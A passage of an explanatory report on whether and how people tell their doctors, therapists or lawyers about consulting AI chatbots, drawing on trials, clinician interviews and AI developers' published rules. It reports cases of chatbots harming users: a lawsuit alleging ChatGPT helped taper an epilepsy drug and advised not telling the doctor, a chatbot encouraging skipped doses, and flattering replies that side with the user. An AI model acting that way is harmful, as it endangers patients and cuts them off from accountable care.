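| Answered again after 14 days | 95 conversations |
| Had seen a clinician by then | 59 conversations |

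Most people never started. Of the 1,957 conversations that did begin, the researchers excluded 1,091, mostly because they were empty or not about health.

Randomisation makes groups alike at the start, but they can become different if different kinds of people drop out. The analysis included half of those who started with the five-step chatbot (667 of 1,335) and 42% of the comparison group (135 of 321). The remaining groups were preparing for somewhat different visits, with specialist appointments accounting for 35.2% of the five-step conversations and 22.7% of the others. The gains in feeling prepared and knowing what to ask remained after adjustment for visit type, age and other recorded characteristics, but adjustment cannot fully correct for unknown reasons for dropping out.

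The researchers' "modified intention-to-treat" analysis leaves out everyone who never used the chatbot, so, unlike the Sichuan experiment, it doesn't measure the average effect of offering it. The results suggest that the structure helps people who are keen enough to use such a tool, but they provide little evidence about what a clinic would gain by sending a link to all its patients.

The study also excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy. Patients may find some of these subjects especially hard to raise with a doctor, so the study left out people for whom preparation might most change what they say.

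### Why better preparation is not more disclosure

The study did not measure whether anyone told a clinician about the chatbot. The main survey took place before the visit, when participants had not yet seen the clinician. The researchers published the instructions for all the chatbots, and none includes a suggestion to mention the conversation to the clinician. The prep sheet has headings for the reason for the visit, relevant medical history, what to expect and questions to ask, but none for what the chatbot suggested or what the user did as a result.

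In the 14-day survey, among respondents who had seen a clinician, 33 of 46 in the five-step group (71.7%) and 9 of 13 in the comparison group (69.2%) said they had raised the topics they had prepared. The difference is too small to mean anything, since one more yes in the comparison group would have put that group ahead, at 77%.

Even the 71.7% measures at most the disclosure of content. A patient who asks her doctor about alternatives to a drug has raised a prepared topic, but the doctor may not know that a chatbot suggested it. She may also have left out something she had already done, such as halving the dose.

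Preparation could even make patients less likely to mention AI. A patient with three sensible questions looks well organised, so her doctor has little reason to wonder where they came from. But a patient who reads from a prep sheet on her phone may end up explaining what it is. Most of the Sichuan patients who used the chatbot said they had told their doctor, but the hospital had sent them the link. Google's participants used an app unconnected to their clinic.

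The five-step chatbot may still help patients disclose medical information. When a user wants help with medical history, it is instructed to go through everything she takes, including over-the-counter medicines and supplements. The invented patient could tell it that she had stopped her blood pressure tablets, see this on her prep sheet and read it out to her doctor. It would be easy to find out how often this happens by asking in the follow-up survey whether the clinician knew of the AI and whether the patient had mentioned any changes to treatment.

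### A chatbot that sends the conversation to the clinician

With the third approach, the patient doesn't have to remember to say anything. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE, a Google system, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It took their history, repeated it back to them so they could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. Research staff then emailed the clinician the full transcript and a summary.

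Patients gave written consent and received $25, later raised to $50. A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was in distress or at risk, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any mistakes. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they added a remark on three occasions, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

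Patients viewed AI more favourably after the conversation, and still did after the appointment. In interviews, they said that AMIE helped them organise their thoughts and that its language was easy to understand. But fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy, and some wanted a clearer explanation of how their data would reach their clinicians.

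Such doubts could lead patients to leave things out of a conversation that they know their doctor will read. But at least two people who had booked appointments for one reason told AMIE about another, which was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Brodeur and colleagues had to remove both from the study because AMIE had not been tested on psychiatric problems and the hospital's ethics rules excluded pregnant patients. These cases suggest that some patients will type what they did not tell the clinic when booking, even with a physician watching.

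Clinicians who read the transcript or summary before the visit mostly liked it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits that took place, and for 16 of these they said they had not had a chance to read it beforehand. For the other 44, they found it helpful in 75% of cases, trusted the information in 64%, and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. They rated it somewhat unhelpful in four cases and somewhat harmful in one.

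The clinician had read the material in only 44 of the 98 visits. Part of the problem was that AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so staff had to send everything by email. Some clinicians also complained that the material arrived outside their normal preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once. Connecting AMIE to the records would put the transcript in the right place, but someone would still have to read it.

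Brodeur and colleagues also interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients. They said visits had shifted from gathering information to checking it, and they compared the summaries to a third-year medical student's work. The supervising physicians worried that colleagues might settle too early on a diagnosis from AMIE's list. The list contained the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, but AMIE's first suggestion was right in only 55, so a hurried clinician who read only that suggestion would often start with the wrong diagnosis.

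Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Patients might have been just as well organised after filling in a good paper form. They also knew that a physician was watching, so they may have been more careful than they would be with a chatbot at home.

A larger trial in China did have a comparison group. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2,069 patients saw one of 111 specialists, some of them after a chatbot called PreA had taken their history and written a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. The first group also rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 against 3.44. According to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, patients spent about three and a half minutes with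 PreA, which is more time than the specialist saved. Specialists found PreA's reports more helpful than the comparison group's, which is unsurprising because the latter contained only the patient's age and sex.

In Sichuan, by contrast, patients with the chatbot link reported slightly worse communication. This may be because PreA's specialists had read a report before seeing the patient, while the Sichuan doctors knew only what the patient chose to tell them. But the trials used different chatbots in different hospitals, so the difference is only weak evidence that passing the conversation on to the doctor helps.

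### Consent, workload and what the professional learns

| Approach | Client's consent | Extra work | What the professional learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional asks | Client decides with each answer | From a minute to most of a session | The source first, and the content if the professional follows up |
| Tool prepares the client | Client decides what to bring to the visit | Mostly the client's | Whatever the client raises, often without the source |
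| System passes the conversation on | Client agrees before the conversation begins | Reading, plus live supervision in the AMIE study | Source and content, but only of that conversation |

Consent is weakest in the third approach because the client agrees before she knows what she will say. A woman who starts by describing a cough may end up typing about her drinking. She could stop and ask that the conversation not be shared, but few people would find that easy. Letting her read and approve the summary before it goes to the doctor would give her back some control.

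The third approach also requires the most work from the professional. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes on each transcript needs another hour a day. She might save some of that time during the visits, as PreA's specialists did, but they received a structured report, not just a transcript.

An AMIE transcript gives a doctor a full record of one AI consultation, but not of any others the patient has had. Almost a quarter of the patients in the study had already used a chatbot for their own health, and the transcript would not show what they had learned from it unless they brought it up. Patients may also take embarrassing problems to ChatGPT instead of the official chatbot. A clinic that introduces a system like AMIE still has to ask patients about other AI use.

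### What a handover summary could contain

A handover summary is a short account of an AI conversation for the professional, which the user can hand over or the system can send. It needs much less reading than a transcript. For the patient with the blood pressure tablets, it might say:

> The patient has felt light-headed on standing for about three weeks, with no sense of spinning. They stopped taking their blood pressure tablets two weeks ago after a chatbot listed the tablets as a possible cause, and they want to know whether to restart.

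Her doctor could read this summary in fifteen seconds. It describes what she felt in her own terms, without the word "vertigo", and reports what she did. If she would rather not mention the chatbot, she can delete nine words and her doctor will still know about the tablets. Letting patients edit carries the risk that she will delete the sentence about the tablets too, but she could also have kept quiet about them if there were no summary.

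Someone has to check that the summary is right. The sample prep sheet in the instructions for Google's five-step chatbot lists a sore throat as the reason for the appointment in one place and diabetes in another. AMIE reads its summary back to the patient, which is a sensible precaution, but a patient who mistakenly believes she has vertigo would probably approve a summary that says so.

A summary is a poor substitute for the transcript when the conversation may be evidence of illness. In the case of the 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, doctors reading a summary might have learned only that she was grieving and looking for traces of him online. They would have missed how her requests and the chatbot's replies changed as her conviction grew.

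A lawyer may not want a written summary. Judge Rakoff held that Heppner's AI documents did not become privileged when he gave them to his lawyers, so the other side could also demand a summary that a client produces without her lawyer's request. It is safer for the client to tell her lawyer in private that the AI conversation exists and let the lawyer decide whether anyone should write anything down.

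## What AI assistants are told to do and what they do

Professionals can ask about AI use only when they next see the client. An AI assistant could raise the subject earlier, in the conversation where a client decides to stop a drug or pastes in a lawyer's memo. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their models should direct people to professionals, but that advice is of little help to someone who already has one.

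### Referral, disclosure prompt and handover summary

If the invented patient had told the chatbot that she was stopping her blood pressure tablets two weeks before her appointment, it could have responded in three ways:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Referral | "Please see a doctor about this." |
| Disclosure prompt | "At your appointment, tell your doctor that you stopped the tablets after this conversation." |
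| Handover summary | "Light-headed on standing. Stopped blood pressure tablets two weeks before this visit, after using a chatbot." |

The referral adds little unless it includes advice not to wait two weeks. She could follow it and still tell her doctor only that she has been "getting vertigo". The disclosure prompt draws her attention to what her doctor most needs to hear, and would be less useful if it covered only her use of the chatbot. With the handover summary, she doesn't have to remember the fact or put it into words, but she still has to give the summary to her doctor.

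### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. According to *Directional AI Advice*'s summary of the April 2025 version, models should give medical information but not definitive advice, and should include disclaimers directing users to licensed professionals. On mental health, they should not diagnose or recommend particular treatments or medicines.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the main rule in an early version of the Model Spec as "Provide information without giving regulated advice". It places the rule at "developer level", meaning that a company building a product on the model could change the rule but the product's users could not. A hospital could therefore allow more specific advice in its own app.

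The blogger phosseini describes one of OpenAI's examples from that period, which happens to resemble the invented case. A user feels dizzy, and the model mentions general causes such as dehydration or low blood pressure. It also encourages the user to see a professional. A model could follow this example without asking whether the user takes anything that lowers blood pressure, or has a doctor who prescribed it.

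The aims in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A referral serves that aim whether or not the user needed it. A disclosure prompt might work against it, because a patient who follows the prompt may get a chatbot's bad advice written into her medical notes. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has more reason to write referrals than disclosure prompts, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI avoids disclosure prompts.

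Some later rules come closer to addressing hidden consultation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added a section to its rules called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section is among the highest-level rules, which developers and users cannot override. The same update extended the self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusions and mania, telling models to acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs.

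In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Models should refuse to help teenagers conceal harm and, when a risk seems credible, should encourage them to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals. If a 16-year-old asks how to keep her therapist from noticing that she has stopped eating, ChatGPT should refuse and encourage her to tell someone. This is close to a disclosure prompt, but it encourages her to disclose the danger rather than her conversation with the AI. If a 30-year-old asks the same question, only the general rules apply.

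The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A doctor giving a second opinion would normally want to know what the first doctor prescribed, so a model following this value might ask about existing treatment before suggesting causes.

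The guidance on human agency is the most relevant to disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about people who might later regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By that reasoning, ChatGPT could tell the woman that her doctor may raise her dose if she doesn't mention the tablets, but it should not message the surgery just because it expects her to agree later.

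Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example has an obvious answer, since most people would welcome the reminder. It's harder to know what to do about the man in Türkiye whose doctor threw down his printed chatbot answer. He knows what could happen if he mentions AI again, so a model that kept urging him to would not be pointing out anything he had overlooked.

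Mowshowitz considers the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec similar in practice to the old one, so the older approach to medical and legal advice may well survive in some form. The rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

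OpenAI also has usage policies for its customers. In 2025, rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. The Decoder reported that earlier versions of the policies had already warned about advice that "requires a license". OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic takes a similar approach to referral. *Directional AI Advice* reports that the company has said it designed Claude to add disclaimers where the context calls for them, acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to healthcare professionals for personal guidance. Acknowledging uncertainty would be of some help to a user who already has a doctor, because it leaves more room for the doctor to disagree.

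Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. In principle, a model that understands the reasons behind its instructions doesn't need a rule about blood pressure tablets, because it can work out that a doctor who doesn't know about them may make a mistake. Only tests of actual conversations could show whether Claude does this reliably.

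Google's visit-preparation chatbot is for people who already have an appointment, but its published instructions do not include a suggestion to mention the AI.

### What ChatGPT offers for appointments

OpenAI announced a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026 for a small group of early users and began offering it to all adult users in the United States in July. People can connect their medical records and data from Apple Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists suggested questions such as "Can you summarize my latest bloodwork before my appointment?" The July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), adds summaries of what has changed since the last appointment, plain explanations of a doctor's notes and questions for a follow-up visit.

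These features are clearly meant for people who have a doctor. OpenAI describes the product as supporting medical care, not replacing it, and encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. Neither announcement suggests telling the provider about ChatGPT, nor does OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*.

The help page does describe a situation much like the invented one. ChatGPT keeps a list of the user's current medicines, and a user who has stopped taking one can ask ChatGPT to update the list. ChatGPT saves the change and confirms it in the conversation, but it can't edit the doctor's records. The woman could therefore report that she had stopped her tablets and see the change confirmed while her doctor's records still listed them. She might feel that she had dealt with the matter. A line below the confirmation, such as "Your doctor's records may still list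 this medicine", would correct that impression.

OpenAI describes no feature for sending a summary to a clinician. Users can copy text or show it on a phone, and the July announcement quotes an early tester who liked being able to create summaries to share with a physical therapist or trainer. This promotional quote suggests that people can make such summaries with ChatGPT, but not that the therapist read them or found them accurate. ChatGPT can also act through other connected apps. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data, and says that extra safeguards check whether such sharing matches the user's request. ChatGPT could perhaps send a summary to a clinic in the same way, though OpenAI does not mention that use.

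The January version let users instruct ChatGPT to avoid sensitive topics. Someone who shares a screen with family may need this, but it could also affect what users tell their doctors. If a man asks ChatGPT not to mention his drinking and later asks it what to raise at his appointment, the list may leave out the drinking.

Where a company puts a disclosure prompt also affects how many conversations it reaches. Among the early users, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the special health section. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. A reminder that appeared only in the health section would have missed most of these health-related conversations.

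OpenAI says that hundreds of physicians help it test how models answer health questions. The qualities it lists are accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and "appropriate escalation", which mostly means referral, such as recognising when someone needs urgent care. OpenAI does not list reminding patients what to tell their doctors as a separate quality, though the physicians who write the marking criteria could give credit for it, perhaps under completeness. A model can therefore improve on such tests without getting better at giving these reminders.

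### What audits of disclaimers and referrals measure

*Directional AI Advice* cites two audits by Sharma and colleagues (2025) and Reis and colleagues (2026) of how models answer health questions. Models gave more disclaimers and referral advice when a question was more urgent. Their responses also differed between developers and changed over time.

Developers may intend some of the change. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, partly to reduce unnecessary caveats that interrupted the conversation. People probably learn to skip a warning that appears under every answer. But a developer who trains a model to add fewer caveats has to make sure it still gives the useful ones.

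Urgent symptoms justify a firmer referral, but urgency is a poor guide to when people should disclose something. If the invented patient felt well after stopping her tablets, her message to the chatbot would contain nothing alarming, but her doctor would still need to know she had stopped. A model that reacts only to worrying symptoms would miss both her and the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks it 20 times a day whether he locked the door.

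As *Directional AI Advice* describes them, the two audits cover disclaimers and referrals, but not how often a model suggests telling a professional about the conversation or what came of it. A high referral rate could give a false impression of safety, since "see a doctor" counts as a referral even if the user saw one yesterday.

Case reports contain only scattered examples. ChatGPT advised the man with double vision to tell his doctor, while the chatbot called Noah encouraged a patient to skip doses.

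An audit of how often assistants encourage disclosure would not be hard to design. Researchers could write several hundred messages in which a user is about to change a treatment, and vary whether the user mentions a doctor and an approaching appointment. They would separately count referrals, suggestions to tell the doctor about the AI, and suggestions to tell the doctor about the change of treatment. The messages that don't mention a doctor would be the most informative, because many people leave that out, and a model can then find out whether they have one only by asking.

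### When the assistant hears one side

A client who complains to a chatbot about a professional gives it only one side of the story. In the South Korean case of the angry patient, ChatGPT may have given a reasonable answer to an incomplete description.

OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. This should help when a client writes that antidepressants never work, but it may not help when she writes "My therapist just sat there when I told her I felt worse", which could be true. The therapist may have been inattentive, or she may have waited because the client usually changes the subject when comforted. The chatbot can't tell which, so the safest reply would probably take the hurt seriously and ask whether the client has told her therapist how the silence felt.

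Making a model less flattering solves only part of the problem, because a model can stop telling a client how insightful she is and still agree that her therapist is cold. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements. The update covered users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

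A good test would describe the same disagreement twice, once as the client sees it and once as the professional does. If the model sides with whoever is writing, the account is swaying it. The test would also need cases in which the professional is wrong, because a model that always defends the doctor would fail people like the man whose inherited fever had gone undiagnosed since childhood. Ideally, the model would reach the same view from both accounts, or say both times that it can't judge without hearing more.

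### When a safety message feels like rejection

People don't always welcome advice to seek help elsewhere. Kahlon and colleagues describe interviews from 2024 with 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support. The participants' experiences were positive overall, but some disliked the safety messages that appeared when they wrote something concerning. They felt these messages disrupted an emotional refuge, and some took them as rejection at their lowest point.

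One interviewee began to censor what they wrote after meeting such messages. Kahlon and colleagues think other studies support this, but one person is weak evidence, and the chatbots were older. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, with advice from mental health experts, to recognise distress better and point people to crisis services while remaining supportive. Users of current models may therefore feel less rejected, though OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on users' reactions.

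Even if few people censor themselves, the effect could be serious for those who do, because a message meant to connect them with professional help could make them harder to help. Suppose a man learns that the word "hopeless" brings up a helpline number, so he writes "tired" instead. The chatbot then responds to a milder account of his state, and his therapist will get the same account if he later shares the conversation or a handover summary with her.

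Wording probably matters a lot. "I can't help with this. Please talk to your therapist" ends the conversation and makes the therapist sound like a punishment. An assistant could instead keep listening and later ask, "Would you like to work out how to tell her about this on Thursday?" This is still a disclosure prompt, but it offers help with something difficult and leaves the choice to him. If he may be in immediate danger, the assistant should mention emergency help straight away, even if that might annoy him.

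A prompt should also say what to disclose and why. "Remember to tell your doctor about your AI use" sounds like a rule about AI, and a patient who fears disapproval has good reason to ignore it. "Your doctor may raise your dose if she thinks you still take these tablets" gives a reason unrelated to AI. *Directional AI Advice* cites research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes were high. People might follow a disclosure prompt as readily, although admitting something to a doctor takes more courage than trying a new diet.

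The best moment for a reminder depends on the profession. A patient might benefit from one when she decides to change a treatment and another shortly before the appointment, because she may forget in the two weeks between. ChatGPT can already remember goals that people mention in health conversations, so it could in principle bring up the tablets again when she asks for help preparing her questions. If it did so in every conversation, she would soon stop reading the reminders.

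A client in therapy may need more time. If she has just described something shameful for the first time and the chatbot immediately suggests telling her therapist, she could feel that it is passing her on. It would be gentler to respond to what she said first and suggest telling her therapist near the end of the conversation.

A reminder given after a client has pasted in her lawyer's memo may come too late to preserve legal privilege. When she writes "My lawyer sent me a memo, can I paste it here?", the assistant should suggest that she ask her lawyer first.

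## Should an assistant encourage users to tell the professional

A disclosure prompt takes a few seconds to read, but a user who follows it may have to face an irritated doctor or find the conversation mentioned in her medical notes. An assistant should therefore decide whether to give the prompt based on what the professional could do with the information.

### What a professional can do with the information

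Jordan Dale, a doctor and chief health AI officer at a Houston hospital, sometimes sees patients whose AI gave them a different diagnosis. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that Dale likes these patients to take him through the conversation. Once, he saw from the questions that the patient had forgotten to list all their medicines. A doctor who heard only the AI's conclusion could disagree with it, but would find it harder to show the patient where it went wrong.

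A professional can also explain why a treatment that an AI described doesn't suit the patient. Sim (2026), in *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI*, describes a man due to have surgery for large bladder stones and a severely obstructed prostate. He had used AI to research a procedure that blocks some of the prostate's blood supply. His urologist, Ashwin Ramaswamy, would never have recommended it, because it would have left some of his problems untreated. Because the man wanted to discuss it, Ramaswamy had a chance to explain this. If the man had kept quiet, he might have gone into surgery believing that his surgeon had overlooked a gentler option.

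Finally, the professional can learn what the client has already done. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 young adults in the United States about how AI should support people in distress. One had researched her medicine with a chatbot and later stopped taking it. She had told her doctor that she would do some research, but probably not that she would use a chatbot. Liu and Ishfaq think this kept her doctor from responding to her reasoning. But she told them she stopped because the drug didn't seem to work and took away her appetite. A doctor who heard both reasons could have changed the prescription without knowing about the chatbot.

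A client's conversations with an AI can be useful material in therapy. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* argues that what clients seek from an AI can show a therapist what those clients find missing in other people, including the therapist.

Liu and Ishfaq also draw on the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy about how people depend on and look after one another. They conclude that designers should consider how a chatbot affects the user's relationships as well as the user. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, raises the question of accountability, since a patient who consults a chatbot directly may bypass clinicians altogether. If she tells her doctor, someone accountable for the advice can at least review it.

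### Objections to encouraging disclosure

Many people would object to telling the professional on privacy grounds. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites an October Pew survey in which 51% of Americans worried about the privacy and security of their data when healthcare involves AI. But someone who has typed her symptoms into a chatbot has already told a company. Her doctor has a duty of confidentiality, while HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover consumer products such as ChatGPT Health. This only partly answers the objection, because people also want privacy from those they know. A man may not mind a company storing an account of his impotence but mind very much if his family's doctor hears about it.

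An AI conversation can contain other people's secrets too. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants wrote "person A" and "person B" instead of names when she asked for advice. A client who summarizes a conversation for her therapist can leave other people's secrets out, but if she hands over the whole transcript, she discloses any it contains.

Another objection is that adults have the right to decide what to tell a doctor. This is a good reason not to press people, but a weak reason not to inform them, because a patient who doesn't realise that her doctor may raise her dose has not chosen to take that risk.

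The fear of dismissal has some basis. In *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, from Becker's Hospital Review, the Florida internist Jason Goldman describes patients who answer his recommendations by saying they will ask AI. His reaction is "Then why are you here?" His frustration is understandable, since some patients have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol drugs. Campos and colleagues cite a study outside healthcare in which people saw a conversation partner as less cooperative when they thought the partner's replies came from an AI.

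Other doctors are trying to change this. InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical publication, quotes one who tells colleagues to treat patients' AI findings as a chance to consider what they might have missed. Adam Rodman, the Boston internist, tells his patients that many doctors use AI too, according to Zocdoc. These efforts don't help a patient whose own doctor disagrees with them. She can lower the risk by starting with her symptoms or her question, and mentioning the chatbot only if the doctor asks or needs to know.

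What a patient says may also stay in her records for years. Some clinics now use AI that listens to visits and helps write the notes. Gerke and Simon (2025) examine this practice in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*. The notes could therefore include a passing remark about a chatbot that a doctor would have left out. Most patients have little to fear from this, but a mother in a custody dispute may not want her notes to say that she confides in a chatbot every night. She can ask what the doctor will record before she goes into detail. But if she has stopped a drug, that belongs in the notes because the next doctor will need to know. An assistant should not promise her that anything she says will stay out of her records.

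Sometimes the professional is part of the problem. Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death* discusses Sam Nelson, who died after combining Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a plant product that some people take for pain. It attributes such deaths to patients not speaking candidly with their doctors about drugs, but adds that most doctors will call kratom dangerous and end the conversation. Benton notes that doctors have often dismissed the concerns of women and minority patients. If a client's therapist has made sexual remarks, an assistant should not cheerfully suggest raising it at the next session. The client may need another therapist, a regulator or a friend. An assistant should therefore sometimes suggest telling somebody else, though this doesn't count against disclosure in general.

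Repeated prompts can also do harm. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) studied people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. None of the survey respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had consistently referred them to one. One respondent said the constant helpline information had made their distress worse. Yet 60% had taken some positive step after the conversation, including one who had calmed down enough to call their regular therapist in the morning. People may be more willing to contact someone they already trust than a stranger, though a single case is weak evidence.

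### Five possible policies

An assistant that says nothing about disclosure avoids annoying users or sending them into an unpleasant appointment. It leaves professionals to ask about AI use, and 71.8% of all respondents in the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits* thought physicians should ask. But a doctor can ask only at the next visit, and by then the patient may have been off her tablets for weeks.

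A standard referral is easy to write and sometimes sends a person to a doctor they would not otherwise have seen, but it is already nearly universal. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models, with each case written from the viewpoints of a patient, a caregiver and a clinician. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, so developers would gain little by adding more referrals. The share was only 66% in replies to clinicians, so models evidently adjust this advice to the person asking. They could presumably also adjust it for someone who says she already has a doctor.

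Prompting users only under certain conditions would spare them most of the irritation. Suppose that in 40 of every 1,000 health conversations the user has changed a treatment or is about to. An assistant that always encourages disclosure gives 1,000 prompts, of which 40 (4%) are useful. One that recognises 80% of those 40 conversations and wrongly prompts in 5% of the other 960 gives 32 useful prompts and 48 unnecessary ones. This makes 40% of its prompts useful, so users have more reason to read them, but it misses eight people who needed one. These numbers are invented, and developers would have to measure the real ones.

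Offering to draft what to say helps people who want to tell the professional but can't find the words. Several of Liu and Ishfaq's participants already used AI this way for difficult conversations with family. They treated its suggestions as a starting point, and many disliked the idea of sending AI-written messages unchanged. A fluent draft can make the user sound surer than she is or replace her description of a symptom with a diagnosis, so it should be short and easy to change. Rodman advises patients to bring three questions in order of priority instead of a list of 20, and three is a sensible limit for a draft too.

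Automatic sharing with consent means clients can't forget to tell the professional, and it may increase trust. Rodman told Zocdoc that in his research, patients trusted an AI chat system more when they understood it was connected to their doctor. However, *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, an article on AI and informed consent, warns that patients may click through consent requests as they do with terms and conditions. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants suggested a better option, which is to let users choose to share a particular conversation with a therapist, since they would already know what was in it.

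The best default is probably to prompt users to tell the professional under certain conditions, and to offer a draft of what to say. This reminds users when it matters and helps them act, and nothing leaves the conversation unless they take it to the professional themselves. Sharing should remain an option for people who ask for it.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

The case for encouraging users to tell the professional is strongest when they want to change their treatment. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman who took lamotrigine for epilepsy. She feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find a new job, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, later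 sped it up, and described her symptoms as part of recovery. It also alleges that ChatGPT at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. Her family says the reduction contributed to her death.

These are allegations, but The New York Times has also reported on the chat logs. In them, Wan asked about her concerns with the reduction at least 158 times, and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. An occasional reminder is easy to ignore among so many answers that help with the plan. When a user is coming off a drug that prevents seizures, an assistant should keep telling her that she needs medical supervision, even if this irritates her, and should not supply the next step of the schedule.

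An assistant can suggest that the user talk to someone other than the doctor who prescribed the drug, such as a pharmacist. Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, says that people should never use AI to change or stop a medicine without speaking to a doctor or a pharmacist. A patient who is afraid of her doctor may find a pharmacist easier to talk to, and can often reach one the same day.

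An assistant can also help when a user is about to describe her symptoms in the AI's words. If she wrote earlier that she felt light-headed on standing and now asks how to tell her doctor about her "vertigo", the assistant can suggest that she use her original description, which she can do without mentioning AI.

A user has the right to reject professional advice, but the professional may be able to address the user's worry. A patient who wants to stop a cholesterol drug because her muscles ache might be able to take a lower dose or a different drug. The assistant should encourage her to tell the doctor about the aches before she decides, without implying that stopping the drug would be a mistake.

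The last condition is a danger that the user has confided only to the AI, such as a plan for suicide or violence at home. Here the assistant should accept a higher risk of annoying the user and help them choose someone who can act. It should also tell them, before they speak, that therapists may have to break confidentiality when somebody is in serious danger, because a client who learns this only afterward may not confide in anyone again.

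Most conversations meet none of these conditions. Someone who asks what "high ferritin" means on a blood test needs an explanation, and perhaps a question to take to the doctor, but she doesn't need to be reminded to tell the doctor that she asked an assistant.

### When the source can stay private

*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns doctors' use of AI, argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their health information, but less clearly established claims over the tools clinicians reason with. By the same logic, a doctor needs to know that a patient has stopped taking a drug, but has a much weaker claim to know what helped her decide. The paper still supports telling patients when AI informs their diagnosis or treatment, but clinicians owe patients an account of how they reached a decision, and patients owe clinicians nothing comparable.

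Two patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* disagreed about whether a doctor should tell them about using AI. One said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." The other wanted to know, because he would then understand that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A doctor could likewise want to know that AI had influenced a patient's opinion, particularly if the patient rejects a diagnosis because a chatbot suggested a different one.

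A practical test is whether the professional would do anything differently after learning that the idea came from an AI. If a patient has stopped taking a blood pressure tablet, knowing this usually wouldn't change what the doctor does. Knowing about the AI use would matter when the doctor needs to check what the patient typed, as Dale does, when the conversation may be evidence of illness, when the use has become part of the problem, or when a client has shared legal advice with a chatbot.

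Leaving the source out is different from lying about it. If a patient would rather not mention AI, an assistant can draft "I stopped the tablets because I thought they were making me dizzy", but it should not draft "I read it in the leaflet" unless she did.

### Illustration: a patient who has stopped a drug

In this invented exchange, the patient with high blood pressure writes that she stopped her tablets on Monday and feels less dizzy, and asks what to bring up at her appointment in two weeks. A poor reply would be:

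I'm glad you're feeling better! I suggest asking your doctor what causes vertigo and whether you need a hearing test, and checking with them before you change any medication.

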